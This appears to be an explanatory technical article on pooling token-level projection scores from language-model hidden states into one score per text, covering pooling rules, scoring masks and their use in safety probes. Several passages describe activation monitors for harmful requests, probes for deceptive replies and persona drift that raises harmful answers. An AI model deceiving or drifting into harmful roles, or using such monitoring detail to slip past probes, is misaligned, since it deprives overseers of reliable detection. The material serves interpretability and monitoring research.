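# Pooling token-level projection scores into one score per text in language models

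## What is a token's score along a direction, and why pool it?

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each token it computes a long list of numbers, from which researchers can calculate a score for some property, such as how truthful or altruistic the text is at that point. A reply of 400 tokens then yields 400 scores. Researchers mostly want to know about the whole reply, so they need a rule to combine the scores into one. This step is called pooling.

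### Hidden states

A language model is a stack of layers. After each layer, it holds one vector per token, called the token's hidden state, which usually has several thousand entries. Researchers mostly take this vector from the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines the vector as the sum of the token's input embedding (the vector the model looks up for the token before any processing) and the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to the chosen layer. Attention blocks bring in information from other tokens, while feed-forward blocks work on each token separately.

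Attention in these models is causal, which means that a token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The hidden state at the first word of a text therefore reflects only that word, while the state at the last word can reflect the whole text. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses the state at the final token of the prompt, which covers the instructions and the user's question but cannot reflect the reply. An average over all tokens includes early ones whose states lack most of the context. Work on text embeddings (single vectors that represent a whole text) often treats this as a limitation of averaging, as *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) notes.

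*The Token Not Taken* (2026), a paper on randomness in AI agents, has a toy example small enough to work through by hand. Its three tokens have the two-entry hidden states (0.2, 0.1), (0.4, 0.7) and (1.0, 0.5).

### Finding a direction

A direction is a fixed vector with as many entries as a hidden state, and researchers take it to stand for a property. They estimate it from example texts with labels, say true and false answers. The simplest method averages the hidden states of each class and subtracts:

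$$\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the mean state of the texts that have the property and $\mu_0$ is the mean state of those that lack it. Their difference takes little compute and no training, but it ignores how widely the states vary within each class. It also captures every systematic difference between the two sets of examples. For example, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) notes that the mean difference between correct and incorrect programs reflects both correctness and any incidental differences that accompany it.

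Logistic regression, the other common method, fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ is as close as possible to the labels, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The fitted $w$ can point in a different direction from $\Delta\mu$ because it can give less weight to dimensions in which examples of one class vary widely. If both classes follow bell-shaped distributions with the same covariance $\Sigma$, the best direction is $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$, and Sadeghi and Becker point out that logistic regression would find this direction if it were fitted to the full population. In practice there are often fewer examples than dimensions. If the classes are also separable, logistic regression with a vanishing penalty on large weights tends instead towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes. The same labelled texts can therefore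 produce different directions, and different scores for every token, depending on how the direction is fitted.

Fitting estimates the direction, and scoring applies it to new texts. A fair test uses different texts for each step. Fitting usually includes a pooling step, since it needs one vector per example text. Ribeiro and colleagues name two common choices, the state at the last token and the average over the response tokens. Researchers can make a different choice when scoring, which is easy to overlook in a methods section.

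### The token score

Let $v$ be the direction, scaled to length 1, and $h_t$ the hidden state at token $t$. The token score is the dot product

$$s_t = v \cdot h_t$$

which measures how far the hidden state extends along $v$. In the toy example, take $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. The three tokens score 0.2, 0.8 and 1.0.

Scaling $v$ to length 1 prevents its length from multiplying every score along that direction by the same factor. Such a factor wouldn't change the order of the scores, but it would make scores along different directions hard to compare. Comparing scores between models is a bigger problem, which unit length does not solve. Sadeghi and Becker found that the average within-class variance per dimension was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. The standard deviations therefore differ by a factor of several hundred, so a raw score of 5 could be very large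 in the Llama model and negligible in the Gemma model.

Centring subtracts a reference state $m$ from the token's hidden state $h_t$ before projecting. Since $v \cdot (h_t - m) = s_t - v \cdot m$, this shifts every token score by the same constant, which preserves the ranking of tokens but changes what a score of zero means. *Social Priors* (2026), for example, compares a base model with versions of it that have had extra training, and reports the base model's mean projection minus the retrained model's mean, so the base model has a drift of zero by construction. The bias term $b$ in logistic regression is also a constant shift, but it is fitted so that zero falls at the boundary between the classes. Shifting every token score by $c$ also shifts a mean, maximum or last-token score by $c$, but it shifts a plain sum over $n$ tokens by $nc$, so the sums for longer texts move further.

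Dividing by the length (norm) of $h_t$ gives the cosine of the angle between the hidden state and the direction. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) calls this the angular concept score. In the toy example, the first token, (0.2, 0.1), and the third, (1.0, 0.5), point in the same direction, and the third is five times as long. Their token scores are 0.2 and 1.0, but their cosines are both 0.89. The second token has a cosine of 0.99, so it moves from second place to first.

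This carries over to averages. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) shows that a mean projection is a mean of cosines weighted by the norm of each token's hidden state, while a mean cosine cancels the norms. Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear classifiers on raw hidden states, on hidden states scaled to length 1, and on the norm alone, across seven models and four datasets covering truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. The scaled states did almost as well as the raw ones, and the norm alone stayed near chance. For those properties, then, the norm mostly adds unhelpful variation to the score, and how much it adds depends on the model. At the last token of the prompt, norms were fairly uniform in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models and varied far more in Gemma. That comparison is between different texts at one position, whereas an average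 over a whole text also mixes norms from different positions.

### What people use a pooled score for

Some researchers want to know how strongly a text shows a property. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built an altruism direction for the model Qwen 2.5-7B from its answers to 50 moral dilemmas, each asked with prompts that encouraged altruism and prompts that discouraged it. They then had the model play six economic games, averaged the hidden states over each response and projected the average onto the direction. Prompts that encouraged altruism raised both the projection and the altruism ratings that a second language model gave the responses. But prompts that encouraged selfishness gave projections much like those with no prompt. Sun and Zhang suggest that the model may play selfishly by default, or that selfishness may not lie on the same line as altruism, in which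 case a low score would indicate only an absence of altruism.

Others need a decision about whether a text contains something. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes classifiers that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest takes one hidden state per token from a middle layer, computes $w \cdot h_t$ for each and averages the results. If the average exceeds a threshold $\tau$ after adding a bias and applying $\sigma$, the system can step in before the model continues its answer. Unlike a measure of a reply's general tone, a good pooled score for this task has to respond to the harmful part of a prompt even when it is one paragraph among many pages.

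A classifier's false positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful texts it misses. Both rates depend on the threshold for flagging a text. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures performance independently of the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For example, if two harmful texts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless texts score 0.5 and 0.1, the harmful text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. With a threshold of 0.45, the classifier flags one of the harmless texts and misses one of the harmful ones, so both error rates are 50%.

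AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding a constant to every pooled score doesn't change it, but can completely change the error rates at a fixed threshold. A classifier can therefore have an excellent AUROC on a new kind of text and still be useless at the threshold its developers chose earlier. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds on separate validation data by minimising a weighted mix of the two error rates, and gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary, harmless traffic.

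The last use is tracking a property through a conversation, with one pooled score per turn. For this use, being able to compare scores between turns matters more than their absolute level.

### The Assistant Axis

The best-known example of this last use is *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026). Developers train chat models to behave as a helpful assistant, but the models can also play other characters, and they sometimes drift into one unprompted. Lu and colleagues looked for a direction that tracks this drift in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

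They began with 275 roles, from *editor* to *ghost*. For each role they wrote five system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and combined them with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses per role. A second language model judged whether each response was fully in the role, somewhat in it or not at all, and the researchers discarded the failures. They then averaged the residual-stream states over all response tokens, normally at the middle layer, to obtain one role vector per role and degree of role-play. Another 1,200 responses to the same questions, with neutral instructions or none, gave a mean state for the default Assistant. The axis is the default Assistant's mean minus the mean of all the fully role-playing vectors:

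$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

So the axis is another mean difference, and a higher score means a more Assistant-like state. The sign is a convention. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis that points from the Assistant towards the personas, so a more Assistant-like state scores lower on it. As a check, Lu and colleagues compared their axis with the direction along which the role vectors vary most, and found a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer in every model.

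To trace drift, they had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems of the kind people bring to a therapist, and the nature of AI. There were 100 conversations per topic for each pairing of a model with a simulated user. For each turn position they averaged the hidden states of the response tokens across all conversations that got that far, and projected the average onto the axis. Averaging first and projecting afterwards sounds different from pooling token scores, but the two are identical, because projection is linear:

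$$v \cdot \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} h_t\right) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} v \cdot h_t$$

Each point of the trace is therefore a mean of token scores. The shortcut works only for means. For instance, an average state does not determine the maximum token score.

In coding and writing conversations, the models drifted slightly but stayed within the Assistant's usual range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they moved well away from it, and this held for all three models and all three simulated users. Anthropic, which employs several of the paper's authors, writes in its public summary that coding keeps models "firmly in Assistant territory", a slightly stronger claim than the paper's. The conversations also lasted only fifteen turns. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined much longer sessions of step-by-step programming and found substantial drift in some of them, mainly in the models' tone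 and how they described themselves. That benchmark judges what models write, not their hidden states, so it does not contradict the trace, but it is a reason for caution in applying the coding result to longer sessions.

A response's position on the axis seems to depend mostly on what the user has just said, so the word "drift", which suggests a slow slide, only partly fits the data. When Lu and colleagues tried to predict a response's score from the user's latest message, the message explained 53–77% of the variance in the score, but only about 10% of the variance in the change from the previous turn. In one conversation, Qwen's score fell when a user told it to play a broker of insider information, and rose again as the user moved on to ordinary requests for explanations.

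The score is also somewhat related to behaviour. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues used the first turn of a conversation to put Qwen into a role, then asked a harmful question. The first turn's mean projection correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers (0.39–0.52), and states at the Assistant end very rarely led to harm. But *demon* produced more harmful answers than *angel*, even though the two roles were a similar distance from the Assistant. A low score means that the model is out of its usual character, but we can't tell from the score alone which character has replaced it.

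Every measurement of this kind, including each point in these traces, requires two choices. The first is the scoring mask, the set of tokens whose scores count. Lu and colleagues counted the model's response tokens and left out the user's, whereas a classifier that screens prompts has to count the user's tokens. The second is the pooling rule, the function that combines the scores inside the mask. The traces use the mean. These choices affect the result even for the three-token toy text, where the mean over all tokens is 0.67 and the score at the last token is 1.0.

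## What does each pooling rule compute?

A pooling rule takes the token scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ inside the scoring mask and returns one number. Some rules give a high number when the scores are high throughout a text, and others when a single token or a short passage stands out. To compare them, take a made-up text of eight tokens with these scores:

$$0.2,\quad 0.1,\quad 0.3,\quad 2.4,\quad 2.0,\quad 0.2,\quad -0.1,\quad 0.5$$

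The fourth and fifth tokens score high, and the rest are unremarkable. The table lists the pooling rules that need only the token scores and one or two settings, along with each rule's pooled score for the example.

| Rule | Formula | Question it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $\sum_t s_t$ | How much of the property is there in total? | 5.6 |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t s_t$ | How strong is it on average? | 0.70 |
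| Last token | $s_n$ | How strong is it once the model has processed everything? | 0.5 |
| Maximum | $\max_t s_t$ | Is it strong at any token? | 2.4 |
| Mean of the top $k$ | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t \in T_k} s_t$, where $T_k$ holds the $k$ highest-scoring tokens | Is it strong at several tokens, wherever they are? | 2.2 ($k=2$) |
| Maximum of rolling means | $\max_i \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=0}^{w-1} s_{i+j}$ | Is it strong across any passage of $w$ tokens? | 2.2 ($w=2$) |
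| Maximum of an exponential moving average | $\max_t E_t$, where $E_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)E_{t-1}$ and $E_0 = 0$ | Does it build up at any point? | 1.65 ($\alpha=0.5$) |
| Softmax-weighted mean | $\sum_t w_t s_t$, where $w_t = e^{s_t/\phi} / \sum_j e^{s_j/\phi}$ | How strong is it on average if high tokens count for more? | 1.66 ($\phi=1$) |

The same text scores anywhere from 0.5 to 5.6, so a threshold chosen for one rule is useless for another.

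### Sum, mean and last token

The sum is the mean multiplied by the number of tokens. It would be the right rule if each token score were a log-likelihood ratio from an independent piece of evidence, since those ratios add. But neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so the sum counts much of the same evidence repeatedly, and it grows with the length of the text.

The mean gives every token a weight of $1/n$. In the example, the two high tokens contribute 4.4 of the total 5.6, but dividing by eight gives a pooled score of only 0.70.

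Last-token scoring uses only the last token's projection score. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) argues that the last hidden state can serve as a summary of the text. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues that this summary is compressed and filtered, and that pooling over the sequence can recover information that no single position keeps. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither settles which rule is better for a given property.

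The choice of pooling rule also depends on which tokens researchers used to fit the direction. Sadeghi and Becker point out that the class means and the spread within each class can differ between the last token and other tokens. A direction fitted at the last token may therefore measure something slightly different in the middle of a text.

### Peaks and passages

The maximum rule takes the highest token score as the score for the whole text and ignores the rest. AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, uses this rule to detect concepts. Because one odd token can decide the result, several other rules soften the maximum.

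The mean of the top $k$ requires several high tokens, which can be anywhere in the text, while a rolling mean requires them to be close together. For $k = w = 2$ the two rules give the same score in the example, because the high tokens are adjacent. For $k = w = 3$ the scores differ. The three highest scores are 2.4, 2.0 and 0.5, with a mean of 1.63, although the 0.5 comes three tokens after the others. The highest-scoring window of three contains 0.3, 2.4 and 2.0, with a mean of 1.57. If the two high tokens were at opposite ends of the text, the top-two mean would still be 2.2, but no two-token window could exceed 1.45.

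The window width is a guess at the length of a relevant passage. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used 40-token windows to look for conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. (A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as input.) In a window that wide, a high-scoring three-token phrase gets less than a tenth of the weight. The rule also needs a convention for texts shorter than the window.

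He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, combined the two ideas to stop isolated technical terms in harmless biology or chemistry texts from setting off a detector. They averaged the scores over windows of 16 tokens, then took the mean of the eight highest window averages, so that a detection would depend on several windows. But their formula allows the windows to overlap. A token in the middle of a text belongs to 16 windows, so a single extreme token can raise all eight selected averages. In the eight-token example, the two best two-token windows, with means of 2.2 and 1.35, likewise both contain the fourth token. He and colleagues also penalise uneven window scores in harmless texts during training, which acts on isolated spikes more directly.

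An exponential moving average replaces the window with a memory that fades. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the current token has a weight of one half, the previous one a quarter and the one before that an eighth. For the example, the average runs

$$0.10,\quad 0.10,\quad 0.20,\quad 1.30,\quad 1.65,\quad 0.93,\quad 0.41,\quad 0.46$$

and the rule keeps the highest value, 1.65, at the fifth token. The fourth token on its own reaches only 1.30, so the average rewards two high tokens in a row. Kramár and colleagues credit the rule to earlier work by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, and follow them in fitting the direction with an ordinary mean and switching to the moving average only for scoring. A smaller $\alpha$ gives a longer memory. It also makes the average slower to rise from its starting value of zero: with $\alpha = 0.1$ the example scores just 0.46.

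### From the mean to the maximum

The softmax function turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, with larger weights for larger numbers. The softmax-weighted mean applies this function to the token scores, then uses the resulting weights to average those scores. In the example, at a temperature $\phi$ of 1, the fourth token gets 43% of the weight and the fifth gets 29%, and the pooled score is 1.66.

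The temperature $\phi$ sets how unequal the weights are. As $\phi$ grows, every exponent $s_t/\phi$ approaches zero, so the weights approach $1/n$ and the result approaches the mean. As $\phi$ falls towards zero, the result approaches the maximum, because a token scoring $g$ below the maximum has $e^{-g/\phi}$ times the top token's weight, and this ratio approaches zero. McKenzie and colleagues set $\phi$ to 5, which would give 0.87 in the example, while a temperature of 0.1 would give 2.39.

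The pooled score never moves the wrong way between these limits. Write $\beta = 1/\phi$ and let $A$ be the softmax-weighted mean. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{dA}{d\beta} = \sum_t w_t (s_t - A)^2$$

which is the variance of the scores under the softmax weights. A variance cannot be negative, so lowering the temperature can only raise the pooled score or leave it unchanged.

Multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect on the weights as dividing the temperature by that constant, so a suitable temperature depends on the scale of the scores. In the models that Sadeghi and Becker compared, a typical standard deviation would be about 0.1 for Llama and 70 for Gemma, so at a temperature of 1 the same rule would be close to the mean for Llama and close to the maximum for Gemma. Training can partly compensate by changing the length of the direction, unless the direction is fixed.

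Softmax weighting has a less obvious property too. Raising one token's score changes the pooled score at the rate

$$\frac{\partial A}{\partial s_t} = w_t\left(1 + \frac{s_t - A}{\phi}\right)$$

For a token that scores more than $\phi$ below the pooled score, this rate is negative. Raising the five lowest scores in the example to 0.5 increases the mean but slightly lowers the softmax-weighted mean, from 1.66 to 1.63, because weight shifts from the two high-scoring tokens to the ordinary ones. Doubling the fourth token's score from 2.4 to 4.8 raises the maximum by 2.4 and the softmax-weighted mean by 2.7, because the token gains weight as well as score. The softmax-weighted mean can therefore be more sensitive to an extreme token than the maximum is, even though its value lies between the mean and the maximum.

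Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, saw something similar when they trained probes to recognise the topic and style of short stories. Their softmax pooling, which used a learned vector to set the weights, often fixated on a single token. They preferred a version without the exponential, in which a token's weight is simply $(p \cdot h_t)/n$ for a learned vector $p$. Such weights can be negative and need not add up to 1, so the result isn't a mean. Projecting it onto $v$ gives

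$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_t (p \cdot h_t)(v \cdot h_t)$$

a mean of products of two projections. If $p$ equals $v$, this is the mean squared token score, which is 1.28 in the example and would be the same if every score changed sign.

### Attention weights and MultiMax

In the softmax-weighted mean, one direction determines both how high a token scores and how much it counts. Attention pooling uses a separate direction for each job, a query $q$ for the weights and a value direction $v$ for the scores:

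$$\sum_t w_t \,(v \cdot h_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot h_j}}$$

Training fits both the query and $v$ from labelled texts. The rule is useful when the tokens that matter do not always have the highest scores. However, the query can give too little weight to a token that matters. In an example from McKenzie and colleagues, the word "jammer" had a high score along $v$, but the query gave the most weight to lower-scoring words such as "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the text as low-stakes.

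Several simpler rules are special cases of attention pooling. If $q$ is zero, all weights are equal and the result is the mean. If $q = v/\phi$, the result is the softmax-weighted mean. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, adds a position term to the exponent, making the weight of token $t$ proportional to $e^{q \cdot h_t + bt}$. With $q$ at zero, each token has $e^b$ times the weight of the one before it. At $b = 5$, the last token of a long text gets 99.3% of the weight, and as $b$ goes to infinity the rule becomes last-token scoring. At $b = \ln 2$, the weights halve with each step back, as in an exponential moving average with $\alpha = 0.5$, except that they always add up to 1. Without a position term, attention pooling can approximate last-token scoring only if the final hidden state has a distinguishing feature, for example because every text ends with the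 same closing marker.

An attention probe can have several heads, each with its own query and value direction, and it adds up their results. Kramár and colleagues found that softmax weights set off too many false alarms on long texts, and replaced them with a maximum in each head:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_t \,(v_h \cdot y_t)$$

This rule is called MultiMax. Here $y_t$ is the hidden state after a small neural network has transformed it. With one head and no transformation, MultiMax is the ordinary maximum. With more heads, it can combine evidence from different places in the text. Suppose one head gives the example's eight scores, which peak at 2.4, and a second head peaks at 1.5 on the second token. The pooled score is then 2.4 + 1.5 = 3.9, although no single token has that score. This is useful when a text counts as harmful because it combines two separate ingredients, such as a target and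 a method.

Kramár and colleagues also combined attention with rolling means. For every window of ten tokens, they took the attention-weighted mean, and then kept the highest window:

$$\max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} a_j \,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} a_j}$$

where $a_j$ is the attention weight of token $j$. Dividing by the weights inside the window removes any information about how relevant the window is as a whole. Ten tokens that the query almost ignores can still win if their scores along $v$ are high. The attention weights decide which tokens count inside a window, but not which windows count.

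### Projecting first or pooling first

For a mean, projecting the hidden states before or after pooling gives the same number, as in the traces along the Assistant Axis. The same is true of any weighted sum, because a dot product is a sum of products and the order of two finite sums does not matter. Let $h_{t,i}$ be entry $i$ of the hidden state at token $t$. For any weights $w_t$,

$$v \cdot \sum_t w_t h_t = \sum_i v_i \sum_t w_t h_{t,i} = \sum_t w_t \sum_i v_i h_{t,i} = \sum_t w_t s_t$$

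Setting every $w_t$ to $1/n$ proves the result for the mean. The proof doesn't depend on how the weights are computed, so it also covers softmax and attention weights, provided that all entries of a hidden state share the same weight. For example, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* pools hidden states with attention weights and then takes the dot product, which gives the same score as taking each token's dot product first and averaging the results with those weights.

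When scoring first and pooling first give the same result, each has a practical advantage. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scores first, which also yields a heatmap of the scores across the text. Pooling first requires storing only one vector per text, which researchers can later project onto a new direction. McKenzie and colleagues compared rules that need the hidden state at every token, and their datasets and stored states took up about 414 GB.

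For other rules, the order of projecting and pooling matters. Take two tokens with hidden states $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. The token scores are 0.6 and 0.8, so the highest token score is 0.8. But *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) and *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) both use "max pooling" to mean taking the largest value of each entry across tokens. That gives the vector $(1, 1)$, which is neither token's hidden state, and its projection is 1.4. The projection can also be lower than the highest token score. Along the direction $(0.8, -0.6)$, the token scores are 0.8 and −0.6, but $(1, 1)$ projects to only 0.2. Two papers that report results for max pooling can therefore be using different rules.

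Cosines fail in the same way. Along $(0.6, 0.8)$, both hidden states have length 1, so their cosines equal their scores and the mean cosine is 0.7. The mean state is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and its cosine with the direction is 0.99. This cosine is higher because the two states point in different directions, which makes their mean shorter, and the cosine divides by that shorter length. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* takes its cosines after pooling. Averaging the cosines of individual tokens computes a different quantity, even if all hidden states have the same length.

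Any other nonlinear step before averaging causes the same problem. For example, neural networks often contain a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying it to the two scores along $(0.8, -0.6)$ gives 0.8 and 0, with a mean of 0.4, while applying it to the mean score gives 0.1. The order can also change a decision when the function is $\sigma$, which converts scores to values between 0 and 1. For token scores of −2 and 6, the mean of the converted scores is 0.56, while converting the mean score of 2 gives 0.88, so a threshold of 0.7 would flag the text only if averaging comes first. For the maximum and the last token, applying $\sigma$ before or after pooling gives the same result, because $\sigma$ always rises with its input and so preserves the ranking of the tokens.

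### Scoring a text while the model writes it

A monitor that runs while the model generates a reply needs a pooled score after every token. *Stop Early, Spend Less* (2026) describes probes whose token scores are used both to evaluate finished texts and to intervene in unfinished ones. Every rule in this section can update the pooled score after each token without recalculating over earlier tokens. The rules differ in how many numbers the monitor must store and whether the running score can fall after it rises.

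| Rule | Numbers to store | Can the running score fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | Yes, after a negative score |
| Mean | 2 (the mean and the token count) | Yes |
| Last token | 1 | Yes |
| Maximum | 1 | No |
| Mean of the top $k$ | $k$ | No, after the first $k$ tokens |
| Maximum of rolling means | The last $w$ scores and the best mean | No |
| Maximum of a moving average | 2 | No |
| Softmax-weighted mean | 2 | Yes |
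| Attention-weighted mean | 2 per head | Yes |
| MultiMax | 1 per head | No |

Attention pooling looks like the hard case, since each new token changes the weights of all the earlier ones. Kramár and colleagues show that it needs only a small update. Let $A_n$ be the weighted mean after $n$ tokens and $Z_n = \sum_{j \le n} e^{q \cdot h_j}$ the sum that normalises the weights. When token $n+1$ arrives, with a score of $s_{n+1}$ along the value direction, all earlier weights shrink by the same factor, $Z_n/Z_{n+1}$. The new mean is therefore

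$$A_{n+1} = A_n + \beta_{n+1}\,(s_{n+1} - A_n), \qquad \beta_{n+1} = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_{n+1}}}{Z_{n+1}}$$

The same update works for the softmax-weighted mean, with $s_j/\phi$ in place of $q \cdot h_j$. In the eight-token example, the softmax-weighted mean is 1.85 after four tokens. The fifth token, with a score of 2.0 and a weight of 0.33, moves the mean to 1.90. Because $Z_n$ can become too large for a computer to represent, Kramár and colleagues store its logarithm. Total computation grows in proportion to text length, and memory stays constant. This does not hold if a probe stacks several layers of attention.

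For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, McKenzie and colleagues estimate that scoring takes about 8,000 operations per token with the mean and 16,000 with softmax or attention pooling, compared with 140 billion to run the model. Their softmax figure looks too high, because the monitor can compute one projection and use it for both the weights and the scores.

He and colleagues nevertheless write that mean, softmax and attention probes need the whole exchange. The final score does depend on every token, but it can be updated as each token arrives. This matters when a monitor acts the first time the score crosses a threshold. In the example, the running mean is 1.0 after five tokens, 0.87 after six and 0.70 at the end. With a threshold of 0.9, a monitor that acts immediately would stop this text, while one that waits for the end would let it pass. Acting at the first crossing in effect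 replaces the mean with the maximum of all the running means, so a threshold chosen on finished texts will produce more alarms than expected. With the maximum, MultiMax or either of the two smoothed maxima, an early alarm always agrees with the final decision.

### Where the rules come from

Researchers were combining token vectors into a single vector long before they worked with directions in language models. Agarwal (2026) traces part of this history in *PoolBench*, a benchmark of pooling rules. Google trained its 2018 model BERT to represent a whole text in the state at a special marker placed at the start. Last-token scoring also uses a single position as a summary, but models that only predict the next token get no such training, so their last state isn't guaranteed to be a good summary. Other researchers represented a sentence by a weighted average of its word vectors, with lower weights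 for common words, or used a plain average for searching documents. The three pooling rules in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (last-token, mean and per-entry maximum) come from Reimers and Gurevych's 2019 work on sentence embeddings.

The windowed rules resemble the convolutional text classifiers from 2011 and 2014 that Kramár and colleagues cite. These networks slide a filter along a text and keep the filter's highest response. A filter of width $w$ has a separate vector for each position in the window. The maximum of rolling means is the special case in which all of these vectors equal $v/w$, so reordering the token scores within a window doesn't change that window's score. MultiMax corresponds to several filters of width one, each with its own maximum.

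Multiple-instance learning is the study of how to learn about items when only groups of items have labels. Here the tokens are the items and the text is the group. In the work of He and colleagues, each exchange between a user and an assistant has one label, but every token needs a prediction. The classic assumption is that a group is positive if at least one of its items is, which corresponds to taking the maximum score. If a text is positive only when several tokens are, the mean of the top $k$ fits better. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that high-stakes conversations often fit neither description, because the label can depend on context from every token, which favours rules that give all tokens some weight.

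The assumption also affects how researchers fit a direction. If they fit $v$ using the mean, every token in a text contributes equally to each adjustment of $v$. If they use the maximum, only the highest-scoring token contributes, so if $v$ initially gives the wrong word the highest score, training may keep adjusting $v$ based on that word. Softmax weights let several tokens contribute. Some of the MultiMax probes of Kramár and colleagues use these weights in training and the maximum only for scoring.

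## Which tokens should count?

The same pooling rule can measure quite different things depending on which tokens the scoring mask includes. In a chat transcript, a mask can include or leave out the system prompt, the user's messages, the model's replies, any reasoning before a reply, and the template tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends.

### The usual masks

A mask selects which token positions count toward the score, but earlier tokens that it excludes can still influence the score through later hidden states. For example, counting only the reply excludes the prompt's token scores, but the prompt still affects every hidden state in the reply.

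| Scoring mask | What the score can reflect | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text | The property anywhere in the transcript | Mixes speakers, and includes early tokens with little context |
| Prompt only | What the user asked for | Nothing the model goes on to write |
| Last prompt token | The whole prompt, just before the reply starts | A single position, and the reply may turn out differently |
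| Response only | The reply and the prompt behind it | Cannot separate the two |
| Reasoning only | Ideas that the final answer may leave out | Includes restated questions and ideas the model drops |
| Final answer only | What the user receives, in light of the reasoning | Leaves out the scores of the reasoning tokens themselves |
| Answer span (the words that give the answer) | The property at the decisive words | Someone has to find those words in every text |
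| Last few tokens | Nearly the whole text, with less reliance on one token | These tokens may be a polite closing phrase |
| One conversation turn | Changes from turn to turn | Earlier turns still influence it |

Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, computed three versions of each character-trait direction, using the average over the prompt, the average over the response and the last prompt token. They used the response average in their experiments. Bajwa and Poesio, in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, choose a mask for each behaviour, which should cover the tokens where the behaviour occurs. In their deception examples, the system prompt tells the model to be honest or deceptive, and the reply begins to state the same true fact in both versions. The mask covers only the start of the reply, seven of 56 tokens in one example. If it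 included the system prompt, a probe could separate the classes by the word "deceptive" alone.

The reply's hidden states can still carry information from the prompt. One test set has 54 examples arranged in pairs. Both versions in a pair have the same question and answer, word for word, and only the situation described in the system prompt makes the answer honest or deceptive. Four of the five probes reached an AUROC above 0.95 while counting only the answer's tokens. Since the words were identical, the difference in scores must have come from the prompt. The AUROC doesn't show whether the states represent the answer as a lie or carry over something else that differs between the prompts. On a second test set, where the replies differed, the best probe reached only 0.71. One useful control would be to score the same reply after a neutral prompt, because any change in the score would then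 come from the prompt.

Bajwa and Poesio also leave out template tokens, which made up 53% of the tokens in their training examples for high-stakes situations. They reason that these tokens are the same in both classes and therefore weaken the signal. If the tokens' scores were also the same, including them would shrink the gap between the class averages to 47% of its size without them. But the pairs with identical answers show that identical tokens can have different hidden states. Only template tokens that come before any difference between the texts are certain to score the same. Later ones can carry information about the message they follow, so the last prompt token can be useful even when it is a template token.

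A narrow mask works best when the evidence is in one place. Sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief, is an example. In Bajwa and Poesio's data, the user claims that Bishkek is in Germany, and the two replies differ only in the country named at the end. The last-token mean difference performed best on their arithmetic test, with an AUROC of 0.88, and the two probes that averaged over the reply came last. For high-stakes situations, where the evidence can be anywhere in a conversation, the last-token probes came last at 0.69, compared with 0.77 for the best average. The last token suits the sycophancy data because those replies end with the answer. If the model added a closing sentence, an answer span would probably be safer.

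### Attention sinks and massive activations

Some tokens have hidden states so large that a single one can noticeably move the average for a whole text. The most common example is the first token, which tends to have massive activations, a few entries in its hidden state that are far larger than the rest. In many models it is also an attention sink, meaning that later tokens direct a disproportionate share of their attention to it regardless of its meaning. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers usually regard the massive activations as the cause of the sink. The massive activations are the direct problem for pooling, because the attention a token receives from later tokens doesn't enter its own score.

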